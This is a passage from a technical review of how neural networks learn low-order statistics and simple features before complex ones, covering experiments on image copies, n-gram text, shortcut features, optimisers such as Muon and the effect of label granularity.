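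### Training on photographs, testing on copies

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues reversed the design. They trained networks on real photographs and tested them throughout training on altered ones. A network "uses" statistics up to a given order, in their definition, if it meets two criteria:

- Grafting the low-order statistics of class B onto pictures of class A makes the network label them B.
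- Deleting the information in the higher-order statistics doesn't harm the network's performance.

For the first criterion, they used optimal transport, which gives a set of pictures new statistics while changing the pictures as little as possible. For a single number, such as a picture's brightness, the rule is

$$T(x) = \mu_B + \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}\,(x - \mu_A)$$

where $\mu$ is a class's mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose class A has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and class B has 0.6 and 0.2. A picture of class A with brightness 0.5 is one standard deviation above its class mean, so its new brightness is 0.8, one standard deviation above the mean of B. For whole pictures, a matrix built from the two covariances replaces the ratio. A gentler edit matches only the distribution of each pixel separately. When the researchers gave a photograph of a Pekinese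 dog the pixel distributions of goldfish pictures, its fur turned reddish and the grass darkened, but it was still clearly a dog.

For the second criterion, they generated the most random pictures possible with given statistics. At first order, they drew every pixel independently from the values it takes in the class. At second order, they used Gaussians, and also a version that keeps pixels within the valid range of brightness. They went as far as third order, but the memory and time required rise steeply. For 64-by-64 colour pictures, the full table of third-order statistics would need nearly eight terabytes. A method that never computes the whole table still took 36 hours to generate the pictures, compared with about a minute at second order.

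The experiments used ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2 networks of several sizes, each trained for 65,536 steps. On CIFAR-10, the networks assigned the target class to images grafted with that class's pixel distributions more often than chance from roughly step 16 to step 4,096, and most often near step 512. When the graft included covariances, ConvNeXt assigned the target class to over 40% of images at about step 1,000. Chance is 10%, and a network unaffected by the graft would choose the target class even less often, because it would usually choose the original class.

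The earlier experiment couldn't supply this kind of causal evidence. The edit changed only specified statistics of the picture (approximately, for the pixel distributions), and the network's answer changed with them. But the other 60% of pictures got some other label, so the network was probably already using more than means and covariances at that stage.

Accuracy on the random pictures rose and then fell. It peaked earlier and at a lower level for first-order pictures than for second-order ones. On some datasets, networks briefly did better on pictures with independent pixels than on real photographs. By the end of training, accuracy on the random pictures was often below chance, as expected if the networks had come to rely on structure that these pictures lack.

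The pattern depended on the dataset. Accuracy hardly fell for handwritten digits, whose second-order copies are still recognisable as digits. For photographs of house numbers, accuracy on first-order pictures never exceeded chance. Belrose and colleagues suggest that colours, fonts and backgrounds vary so much in these photographs that averages carry little information about the digit. A network can't start by using the lowest-order statistics if they don't predict the label.

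A complementary approach is to remove low-order statistics from the training images. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes networks trained on images edited so that class means, or means and covariances, no longer predicted the label. Equalising both across classes could backfire, because it sometimes added class information to the higher-order statistics, which networks learned to exploit after many epochs.

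### Token counts are moments too

Text has no pixels to average, but Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies play the same role. Suppose we represent each position in a text by a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all others. The average of the entry for "New" at position 1 is then the frequency of "New" at that position. The product of this entry and the entry for "York" at position 2 equals 1 only when both words are present, so

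$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_{1,\text{New}}\;x_{2,\text{York}}\right] = P(\text{"New York" at positions 1 and 2})$$

Averages of single entries are therefore unigram frequencies, and averages of products of two entries are pair frequencies. The theorem also covers non-adjacent pairs, such as "the" and "dog" in "the big dog". The experiments used only adjacent pairs to save memory, so text generated from bigrams keeps only part of the second-order statistics.

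The researchers generated texts of 2,049 tokens from unigram and bigram frequencies and measured the loss of Pythia models on them at successive checkpoints. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram than for bigram text. This timing fits the checkpoint studies of n-grams, where predictions came closest to word frequencies at about the same stage of training. The loss then rose, as it had for images, until about step 1,000.

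The loss then fell again, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to in-context learning, in which a model uses patterns earlier in a text to predict what comes later. After processing a thousand tokens of random bigrams, a model can identify the kind of text and predict accordingly. Early in training, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had the same loss at every position in a text. At later checkpoints, its loss was lower towards the end.

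The researchers call this evidence correlational, and the timing doesn't fully match. In the six checkpoints they examined, in-context learning of bigram text appeared only after step 8,000, but the loss on that text had been falling since about step 1,000, so something else may have started this second fall. If in-context learning does explain most of it, an early model has low loss on a copy because it knows little beyond n-grams, while a late model has low loss because it can recognise a text made of them.

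### Copies with few tokens per interaction

In an n-gram copy of a text, only a few tokens can influence each other, and they must be neighbours. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) uses copies in which tokens at any distance can interact, but still only a limited number at a time. For example, "hot" and "dog" together raise the probability of "bun" by more than the sum of their separate effects. A copy limited to pairs would lose this three-token interaction.

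To make the copies, they trained simplified transformers to fill in missing tokens. In these models, the attention between two positions doesn't depend on which tokens are there, and a squaring operation separates the layers. Each squaring doubles the number of tokens that can be multiplied together, so a model with $n$ layers captures interactions among at most

$$2^{\,n-1} + 1$$

tokens. Two, four and six layers give limits of 3, 9 and 33. (An appendix gives the limit as $n+1$, but the formula above is the one that follows from repeated squaring.)

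The researchers took 620 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and repeatedly replaced tokens with ones that each simplified model considered likely. The three-token copy contains phrases such as "hungry lion the with not could play the ball". They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer of the BERT type on the real stories and measured its loss on each copy:

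| Largest interaction in the copy | When the loss on the copy stops improving |
|---|---|
| 3 tokens | after about 10,000 steps |
| 9 tokens | after about 30,000 steps |
| 33 tokens | still improving at 100,000 steps |

Until about step 6,000, the loss was nearly the same on all the copies, so what the transformer had learned by then worked about as well without the higher-order interactions. It then stopped improving on one copy after another. A two-layer GPT-Neo model, which predicts the next token, went through the same sequence faster. Its loss on the low-order copies levelled off within 500 steps.

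The transformer's loss on these copies levelled off without rising, unlike Pythia's loss on unigram and bigram text, which rose. Pythia's loss on 3-gram and 4-gram text didn't rise either, so the difference may be due to unigram and bigram text being much further from real language.

The main weakness is the sampling, because the copies began as real passages and may retain traces of them after the replacements. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but for the four-layer copies they got similar losses when they replaced tokens for more than three times as long.

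The stages were clearer in an artificial language whose sequences depended only on interactions among four tokens. The loss of a simplified three-layer transformer plateaued first at the lowest value possible using pairs of tokens, then at the lowest value possible using triples. The layers changed in order from last to first, the reverse of the usual order in image networks. Shortcut connections in this model carry the input directly to the last layer, which can learn pairs without the other layers, whereas the first layer learns only in proportion to the weights above it.

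The experiments with Pythia and TinyStories altered the test text but not the training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that controlled changes to training data would give the strongest evidence but are rare at realistic scale because they are expensive.

### Why higher orders take longer

Recent theory explains the order in which networks learn these statistics by how weak each signal is at the start of training. If one direction in a $d$-dimensional input carries the useful information, a neuron with random weights has an overlap $\alpha$ of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with that direction. When the information is in the statistics of order $k$, each training step increases $\alpha$ by an amount proportional to $\alpha^{k-1}$. With 100 dimensions, $\alpha$ starts at about 0.1, so the first increase is proportional to 0.1 for a covariance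 ($k=2$) and to 0.001 for a fourth-order statistic ($k=4$).

Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, proved that the number of examples a simple denoising model needs grows roughly as $d$ to learn covariances and at least as $d^3$ to learn fourth-order statistics, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions and constants ignored, that is about 100 examples for covariances and at least a million for fourth-order statistics. They also trained a standard diffusion network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, it removed noise from Gaussian copies as well as it did from real images, and after that it did better on the real images.

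Real images are easier to learn from than this theory suggests. Bardone and colleagues showed that learning the fourth-order signal also takes only about $d$ examples if its strength is correlated with that of the second-order signal. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, found another factor that makes learning easier. We can describe any image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). For images whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as patches of cloth, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations, and the phases hold the higher-order structure, including edges.

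In one experiment, a small network learned to tell pictures of cotton from pictures of lace, and was tested on pictures in which the Fourier phases of the two classes had been swapped. Early in training, it did about equally well on the swapped and original pictures, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later in training, the swap reduced its accuracy. In natural images, amplitudes fall steadily as frequency rises. Ricci and colleagues showed that this pattern speeds up the learning of phases even when the amplitudes carry no information about the class.

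Unlike networks early in training, people seem to rely on an image's phases rather than its amplitudes. A picture with the phases of a bird photograph and the amplitudes of a snake photograph looks to people like a noisy bird. The statistics that a network uses first are therefore not the ones people use to recognize a bird, which is a reason to doubt that they correspond closely to categories such as "animal".

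### Do low-order statistics carry the broad categories?

Distributional simplicity bias would explain hypernym bias if the copies of the data used in these experiments preserved broad distinctions better than narrow ones. None of the experiments makes this comparison on the same copies, and no direct test of the link seems to have been published.

Refinetti and colleagues also trained LeNet to sort CIFAR-10 into two groups, one of cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses, the other of planes, cars, birds, ships and trucks. For a while, networks trained on Gaussian copies of the data were as accurate on real photographs as a network trained on the photographs. During this time, it made no difference whether the copy used one Gaussian per group or one per original class. Low-order statistics are therefore enough for early progress on a broad distinction. But the network received the broad labels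 directly, and the ten-class experiments gave the same result for narrow labels.

The choice of groups is a reason for caution. The researchers put birds with ships because pictures of both tend to have blue backgrounds, so a network that relied on average colour might confuse birds with ships before it confused them with dogs.

The timing also counts against a simple link between the two biases. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, networks relied heavily on means and covariances for at most a few thousand steps. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 took six epochs to reach 95% of its best superclass accuracy. With 1.28 million training images, that is more than 7,000 steps even at a batch size of 1,000. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training recipes differ, but it suggests that much of the coarse learning happens after networks start using higher-order statistics.

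We could begin to test the link without training a network at all. Let $\mu_c$ be the average picture of class $c$, $\mu_s$ the average of the $n_s$ class averages in superclass $s$, and $\mu$ the average over all classes. The share of the differences between class averages that lies between superclasses is

$$R = \frac{\sum_s n_s\,\lVert\mu_s-\mu\rVert^2}{\sum_c \lVert\mu_c-\mu\rVert^2}$$

When $C$ classes are split at random into $S$ groups, the expected value is $(S-1)/(C-1)$. This is about 0.2% for three groups of ImageNet classes and 19% for twenty groups of CIFAR-100 classes, the same number as its superclasses. If the real superclasses score no higher than random groups, the averages can't explain why networks learn the superclasses first.

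The next step would be to train a classifier on real photographs with the usual narrow labels and test its early checkpoints on two sets of copies. The mean-only set would keep each class's average picture but give every class the same covariance, while the covariance-only set would keep each class's covariance but give every class the same average picture. If ImageNet's photographs were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, most classes would have enough images to estimate the covariances for each colour channel. We would then measure superclass accuracy on the copies, using random groups of classes of the same sizes as a control. If low-order statistics are enough to distinguish the broad categories, the share of errors that stay inside the right superclass should rise as early on the copies as on the photographs. If it rises only on the photographs, the network must be using something else to recognise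 animals, such as the texture of fur.

A positive result would not show whether the network needs these statistics to learn the broad categories first. To test this, we could shift the pixel values of every animal picture in the same way, so that the average animal picture matches the average artifact picture. This would preserve the differences among animals, and a network trained on the shifted pictures should lose some of its early lead on the broad categories. The shift could backfire, though, because it would also change the value of pure white in every animal picture, which the network might learn to use to recognise animals.

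## Experiments that set an easy feature against a hard one

In ordinary data, easy and hard features usually point to the same answer, so it is difficult to tell which a network relies on. Researchers can separate them by building data in which an easy feature competes with a hard one. In the oldest of these experiments, networks could either learn a shared pattern or memorise each example individually.

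### Shared patterns before random labels

Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A random label follows no pattern, so a network can fit it only by memorising the image. On both datasets, accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels.

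A count of the labels suggests why networks fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. Suppose the training set has 1,000 pictures of trucks, and we replace 400 of their labels with random draws from ten classes. About 640 pictures still have the label "truck", and about 40 have each of the other nine. A step that makes the network answer "truck" for all these pictures lowers the loss on 640 of them, while a step towards "frog" lowers it on only 40. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes the order to gradients early in training, which partly cancel across mislabelled examples but add up for shared patterns. Once the network has fitted the 640, most of the remaining gradient comes from the 360 wrong labels.

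The network's function also became more complex as it fitted the noise. Arpit and colleagues measured complexity by the share of validation images whose predicted label they could change by altering each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. A high share means many images lie close to a boundary between classes. The share rose sharply when the network went from learning the real patterns to fitting the random labels. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a related difference in the middle layers of three kinds of network, which had a higher effective rank (they used more independent directions) after training on random labels than on true ones.

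Early stopping helps with noisy labels because a network stopped at the peak in validation accuracy has learned most of the shared patterns and memorised little of the noise. Arpit and colleagues did not test early stopping, but they compared several other ways to limit memorisation. The most effective was dropout, which switches off random units during training. It limited the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

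The real patterns were simpler than the random labels, but many more examples also shared them, so we can't tell from this experiment what makes a pattern easy.

### A digit joined to a photograph

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues made each image by placing an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph one above the other. Every image in one class had a zero and a car, and every image in the other had a one and a truck, so a network could get the label from either half. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone.

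On the joined images, GoogLeNet and three other convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy and ignored the photographs. Shah and colleagues showed this by replacing the photograph in each test image with one from another test image chosen at random, while keeping the digit and the label the same. About half of the images then had a photograph of the wrong class, but the networks' output scores hardly changed. Shuffling the digits instead made the scores unrelated to the label.

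They ran the same test on artificial data, where they could define simplicity exactly. They defined it as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as the feature allows. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. One number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separated the classes. Each of the other 49 fell into one of five bands that alternated between the classes, so separating them took four cuts. They scored the networks by AUC, which is 1 if the outputs rank every example of one class above every example of the other, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. The AUC was 1.00 after they scrambled all 49 complex features and 0.50 after they scrambled only the simple one. The result was the same with 249 complex features.

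When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex features with the same number of examples, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

A likely cause is that the simple feature removes the error from which the network would have learned the rest. With cross-entropy, the push on the correct class's score is

$$1 - p_{\text{correct}}$$

which is 0.5 for a network that guesses between two classes. If the digit alone brings the probability to 0.99, the push falls to 0.01, and the photograph has only this remnant to contribute to. Coarse categories don't block fine ones in this way. A network that can recognise an animal but not a tabby gives "tabby" a probability of about 1 in 398, so the push is still 0.997. An early feature shuts out later ones only if it already satisfies the labels.

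Networks can rely on a simple feature even when harder features predict the label better. In another dataset, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative in 10% of examples. A network that used it alone could guess half of those correctly, so its accuracy could not exceed 95%. The other features had seven bands each and predicted the label perfectly. Six fully connected networks still scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and the randomisation test showed that they relied on the noisy simple feature. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions instead of using the features that predicted every label.

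### Represented but unused

A network's inner layers can carry information about the photograph even when its answers don't depend on it. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network on the joined images, and with ordinary training it again relied on the digit. Swapping each digit for one of the other class raised the error to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs had no effect.

Yunis then retrained the network repeatedly from new starting weights, each time forbidding the directions it had used most. The method rests on the idea that the most important features lie in the strongest singular directions of each weight matrix. After every round, Yunis added the top three input directions of each matrix $W$ to a list $V$, and in later rounds removed them from the gradient:

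$$\nabla W' = \nabla W\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

The next network could not change its weights along any direction on the list. In the first round, the strongest directions of the first layer looked like digit detectors. In the middle rounds, they responded to finer and finer curves in the digit. The network began using the photograph only when little of the digit remained usable. In late rounds, swapping the photographs produced error rates above 70%. This confirms that the network could learn from the photographs, but that ordinary training does not push it to do so.

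Yunis also trained linear probes on the middle layers to tell cars from trucks. The probes were right 65.1% of the time for networks from early rounds, whose answers did not depend on the photographs, and 69.3% for networks from late rounds. Guessing would score 50%. A network can therefore contain a feature without using it, but these figures are weak evidence that it learned the feature in training. Yunis warns that they are probably too high, because the probe has nearly as much capacity as the network. The 4.2-point gap between early and late rounds is also barely larger than the 3.9-point uncertainty on the later figure.

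Some of the unused information may be left over from the random starting weights, which preserve a little information about every feature of the input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a trained network's representations were more similar to those of an untrained network than to those of a network trained on a different task. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of the 65.1% requires no training.

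Conversely, a network can use a feature that takes up little of its representation. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), easy features account for more of the variation in activity than hard ones, even in networks that compute both. This is partly because networks learn hard features later and can encode them in more ways. For "exactly one of two switches is on", a network can use a single signal or separate signals for "only the left" and "only the right", and an analysis that measures only the single signal will miss the separate ones. The gap disappeared only when the network had learned the hard feature first and the analysis counted every relevant combination of inputs. The size of a feature in the representation is therefore a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

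Blocking directions did not work as well in larger image networks. Yunis compared groups of networks by training a linear probe on each group's combined features for a related task. The groups with blocked directions scored 30.4%, and groups of ordinary networks that differed only in their random initialization scored 29.8%. Yunis suggests that a large network can express an old feature through new directions when the old ones are blocked.

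### What makes a feature win

At least three things could explain why the network relies on the digit rather than the photograph. Recognising the digit may require a simpler function, the digit's patterns may occur more often in the training data, or the digit may be easier to extract from the input.

Biderman and colleagues suggested frequency as the explanation but did not test it with an experiment. Frequency and complexity are hard to separate in the data of Shah and colleagues. Every example in their artificial data contains the simple feature and all the complex ones, which seems to refute the frequency explanation, but a complex feature consists of several smaller patterns, each of which is rarer. Half of the examples lie on each side of the simple feature's single cut, while each of the complex feature's five bands holds only about a fifth of them. Handwritten zeros also look much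 more alike than trucks do.

Parity tasks, in which the label depends on whether certain hidden positions in a string of bits hold an odd or even number of ones, separate them better. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks on 8,000 strings of 16 bits, where about half the bits affected the label. At least 87% of the 65,536 possible strings never occurred in training, yet the networks reached perfect test accuracy, so they can't have relied on recognising familiar strings. The parity rule could still be called frequent in a loose sense, since it applies to every example, but so does any other rule that fits the data, and frequency in that sense can't predict which rule a network will learn.

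Complexity alone doesn't determine which feature a network relies on, either. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that identified the digit. Checking ten positions takes a much simpler rule than reading handwriting. But a convolutional network trained with SGD relied mainly on the handwriting when the pixel was faint compared with the digit as a whole. On images without the pixel, SGD did better than another training method when the training pixel was faint, but worse when it was brighter. The researchers attribute this change to SGD's tendency to favor whichever feature is stronger. The pixel was just as frequent and its rule just as simple at every brightness, so neither property can explain the change.

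Defining simplicity as ease of extraction fits these results best. Hermann and Lampinen used artificial data to control how well each feature predicted the label, and found that an easy feature sometimes suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. Networks that had to recognise both an easy and a hard feature had representations most like those of networks that used only the easy one. Paren reports that Hermann and Lampinen suggest measuring simplicity by how well a linear probe can read a feature from the network before training. This avoids the circularity of defining the easy feature as whichever one the network ends up using.

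The three explanations are not independent, because a feature that is frequent or needs only one cut will often also be easy to extract. The faint pixel is informative because it has some of these properties without the others. It also fits the linear theory of categories, in which the network learns the strongest mode first and a brighter pixel would have a larger singular value.

### When more data changes the winner

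In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty and colleagues turn the competition into arithmetic. Suppose we want to send someone the labels of $N$ pictures that they already have. We can first describe a rule for working out the labels, then send whatever corrections the rule needs. If the rule takes $L$ bits to describe and leaves an average of $h$ bits per label unexplained, the total length of the message is

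$$L + N h$$

A complex rule with values $L_2$ and $h_2$ gives a shorter message than a simple one with $L_1$ and $h_1$ when

$$N\,(h_1 - h_2) > L_2 - L_1$$

The left side is the number of bits saved on the labels, and the right side is the number of extra bits needed to describe the complex rule.

Here is an invented example with two classes. Colour predicts the label in 80% of pictures, shape in 95%, and a set of watermarks in 99%. A rule that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits per label unexplained, one that is right 95% of the time leaves 0.29, and one that is right 99% of the time leaves 0.08. If the rules take 50, 2,000 and 20,000 bits to describe, the total lengths are:

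| Rule | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures | 100,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | **772** | 7,269 | 72,243 |
| Shape | 2,286 | **4,864** | 30,640 |
| Watermarks | 20,081 | 20,808 | **28,079** |

When only the amount of data changes, the shortest message uses colour up to about 4,500 pictures, shape from there to about 87,500, and watermarks beyond that.

To apply this to real networks, Marty and colleagues estimated $L$ for each feature by training networks on increasingly large datasets in which only that feature was informative. They then added up how much worse the networks trained on less data predicted the next labels than the final network did. If a network has to guess the first 500 labels, at one bit each, and then gets every later label right, $L$ is 500 bits. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

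One test of the theory used coloured MNIST digits, and the task was to say whether a digit was below or above five. The digit's shape determined the label, apart from some added noise. Its colour was an unreliable clue, and a small watermark at the edge of the picture could also help a network that had learned many separate patterns. Shuffling each feature across the test pictures and measuring how much accuracy fell showed when the network switched from one feature to another. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was noisier, and began using the watermarks later when there were more patterns to learn.

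This is a strong result because the researchers measured how hard each feature was to learn on its own, then used those measurements to predict what would happen when the features competed. But the measurements come from training the same kind of network, so the theory doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. The networks also switched between features gradually and used both near the switching point, whereas the theory covers only rules that use one feature at a time.

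The same arithmetic may explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues kept to a feature that allows at most 95% accuracy. That feature leaves one bit unexplained in 10% of examples, or an average of 0.1 bits per label. If the seven-band features took 10,000 more bits to describe, using them would shorten the total description only once the network had more than 100,000 examples. But if they were the only features available, a network could learn them from roughly 10,000 examples, since they would save about one bit on each label it would otherwise have to guess.

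### Does the optimiser change the order?

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Muon, a recent optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, treats each layer's update as a matrix and makes all its nonzero singular values approximately equal. If the gradient has the decomposition $G = USV^{\top}$, where $S$ holds the singular values, Muon moves the weights along $UV^{\top}$ rather than along $G$. Weak directions in the gradient therefore get steps about as large as strong ones.

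This should remove the head start of strong modes. Under a simplified version of Muon, both layers of a linear network strengthen every unfinished mode at the same constant rate, so after a time $t$ its overall strength is $t^2$, in suitable units. A mode with singular value $s$ is complete when $t = \sqrt{s}$. Dragutinović and colleagues credit this analysis to Vasudeva and colleagues. For the table of canaries and oaks, it gives:

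| Mode | Singular value | Gradient descent | Simplified Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Animal against plant | 1.73 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Within each pair | 1 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

The two columns use different units of time, so only the order within each column matters. Gradient descent finishes learning the broad distinctions first, while simplified Muon finishes learning them last. If image classifiers behaved like this linear network, hypernym bias would weaken or reverse under Muon. Repeating the ImageNet measurements with both optimisers would test this.

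The digit-plus-pixel experiment tested the same idea in a nonlinear network. With SGD, accuracy on images without the pixel stayed close to accuracy on images with it until accuracy without the pixel peaked. With Muon, the two diverged earlier, which means the network began using the pixel while it was still learning the handwriting. When the researchers gave the digit and the pixel conflicting labels at the end of training, the SGD network mostly followed the digit and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel.

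Earlier studies had claimed that SGD's simplicity bias makes it more prone to such shortcuts than Adam or Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues found that this depends on the data. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on the handwriting than Adam or Muon when the pixel was faint. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better than SGD because it learned both the pixel and the handwriting, while SGD concentrated on the pixel.

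Learning weak features faster can also prevent a network from learning the structure its tasks share. In another experiment, seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output shared one hidden layer. The task was the same for all 49 combinations, but training covered only 14 of them. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly, but only the SGD network also gave the correct outputs for the other 35. This is probably because SGD built up the shared solution one mode at a time, while simplified Muon fitted the trained combinations separately.

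But Muon does not guarantee that a network will learn every feature. When Yunis used it to train a network on the joined digits and photographs, the network still did not use the photographs. Muon equalises the directions present in the gradient, so it can't recover a feature that contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The analysis above also doesn't cover this case, because recognising a truck takes more than one linear mode.

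### Transformers and fully connected networks

The architecture may also affect which feature a network relies on. Paren compared small transformers with fully connected networks on parity tasks, using two measures of each feature. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature gives the correct label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature, and Paren lowered it by lengthening the bit string.

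With noisy labels, the transformers were more likely to learn the parity rule, while the fully connected networks were more likely to memorise the examples. With long strings, the fully connected networks did better and benefited more from more data. Paren concludes that transformers have the stronger simplicity bias, which protects them from noise but makes complex features harder to learn.

Paren acknowledges several confounds in the comparison. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected networks and a lower learning rate. They also used weight decay and dropout, which the fully connected networks did not. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout hinders memorisation of random labels, so it could account for some of the transformers' resistance to noise. Training both architectures with the same dropout would help settle this.

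Neither architecture reliably found a strong feature among weak ones. Paren gave each example five short features that each predicted the label correctly 60% of the time and one longer feature that always did. If the errors of the short features are independent, a majority vote among them is correct about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they usually failed to use the strong feature once it was 10 bits long. The networks could reach a low training loss without learning the rule that generalises, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment with a noisy simple feature.

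More data sometimes made the transformers worse. After 10,000 training steps on 18-bit strings, the results were:

| Training strings | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

With 2,400 strings, the transformer memorised. With 80,000, it learned nothing, having seen each string only about 32 times, compared with about 320 times for 8,000 strings. This is consistent with the compression account, which assumes that training runs long enough to find the shortest description. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer reached 100% on both measures with 80,000 strings. On 22-bit strings, however, a larger training set still slowed the fitting of the training data, even though the network saw each string as often as it did with a smaller set, so repetition can't be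 the whole explanation.

### When the preference helps and when it harms

Simplicity bias helps when the easy feature still holds in new data. With random labels, the alternative to the easy pattern is memorisation, which is useless for new examples. With few examples, a complex rule can also fit by luck or exploit a peculiarity of the training set. In the coloured-digit experiments of Marty and colleagues, the networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they relied less on shape and began to use the watermarks, which predicted the label well in training but would fail in new surroundings. Limiting the data kept the networks using shape, the more reliable feature.

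The bias does harm when the easy feature is a shortcut. A network may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them and then fail on a cow at the beach. Testing on pictures from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the grass in those pictures predicts the label as well as the cow does. On the joined images, a network that ignored every photograph still scored 100%. It was also easy to fool with small alterations. When Shah and colleagues searched for a single alteration that would change a network's answer on many images, 99.3% of it was in the digit's pixels.

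Early stopping preserves whatever the network learned first, so it can help or harm. The SGD network with the faint pixel learned the handwriting first, so stopping at the right moment would have kept it from relying on the shortcut. If the shortcut is the stronger feature, a network stopped early will have learned little else. Choosing when to stop also requires validation data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

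Shah and colleagues tested two standard remedies for the preference for simple features. They combined the predictions of several independently trained networks, and they also trained networks on deliberately altered examples to make them more robust. Both methods helped somewhat, but the networks still ignored the complex features because the simple feature was enough for the data they were trained on.

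Making the shortcut less reliable in the training data has better support. Marty and colleagues found that networks switched to shape with fewer examples when the colours were noisier. In the invented example, if colour were right in 70% of pictures instead of 80%, the network would switch to shape at about 3,300 pictures instead of 4,500.

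## How the choice of labels shapes the representation

Researchers can also keep the training pictures the same and change only the labels. If tabbies and Persians are all labeled "cat", the network doesn't need to tell them apart, and researchers can check whether it learns the difference anyway. If the two have separate labels, they can check whether the network's representation still reflects that both are cats.

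### Training on broad labels

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) explains what a network misses when its labels are broad. The paper models each picture as a set of patches. In a picture of a Persian cat, some patches show a feature that all cats share, such as ear shape. About as many patches show a feature that only Persians have, and the rest are noise. The two features are equally strong. A hard picture, such as a close-up of fur, lacks the shared feature and contains faint traces of dog features.

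Suppose there are $k$ equally common breeds of cat, and the only labels are "cat" and "dog". Every easy picture of a cat contains the feature that all cats share, but only one in $k$ contains the Persian feature. The neurons that detect the shared feature therefore grow about $k$ times as fast as those that detect the Persian feature. Once the shared-feature neurons are strong enough to classify the pictures correctly, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks, as it did for the digit joined to a photograph. The Persian detectors stop growing at about $1/k$ of the strength of the shared-feature detectors, which is 2% if there are 50 breeds.

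Hong and colleagues proved this for a two-layer convolutional network trained only on easy pictures. With broad labels, the network classifies nearly all easy test pictures correctly but misclassifies a substantial share of the hard ones, and longer training doesn't help. With a label for each breed, every picture labelled "Persian" contains both features, so their detectors grow at similar speeds and the network does well on hard pictures too.

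The model explains what broad labels leave out, but it doesn't reproduce hypernym bias. With fine labels, neither kind of detector develops faster than the other. One likely reason is that each class has its own neurons in the model, so a shared feature isn't learned faster for appearing in many classes.

### How fine the labels should be

In their largest experiment, Hong and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the 12.7 million training images of ImageNet-21k, replacing the dataset's 21,843 labels with broader ones from higher up the WordNet tree. They then tested how well the network could learn two other tasks. The first was classifying the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, either after fine-tuning the whole network or with a linear classifier on its frozen features. The second was deciding whether a picture shows a living thing.

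| Labels in pretraining | 1,000 classes, fine-tuned | 1,000 classes, frozen | Error on "living thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% | 81.45% | 6.56% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% | 78.33% | 6.76% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% | 75.66% | 6.70% |
| 519 | 77.53% | 68.95% | 6.97% |
| 160 | 75.53% | 63.65% | 7.31% |
| 38 | 72.75% | 57.35% | 7.55% |
| 2 | not tested | not tested | 7.90% |

The steep fall in the middle columns is unsurprising, because a network that has learned 38 categories must then learn 1,000 narrower ones. The last column is a better test of the theory, since the final task is broad whatever the pretraining labels were. The finest labels reduced the error by 17%. Each level had only one pretraining run, so the small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

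Training on fine labels didn't make the broad distinction easier to recover from the frozen features. A linear classifier on the network trained with 21,843 labels correctly classified 87.5% of pictures as showing a living thing or not, compared with 91.7% for the network trained on that distinction alone. Fine labels helped only after fine-tuning, when all the network's weights could change.

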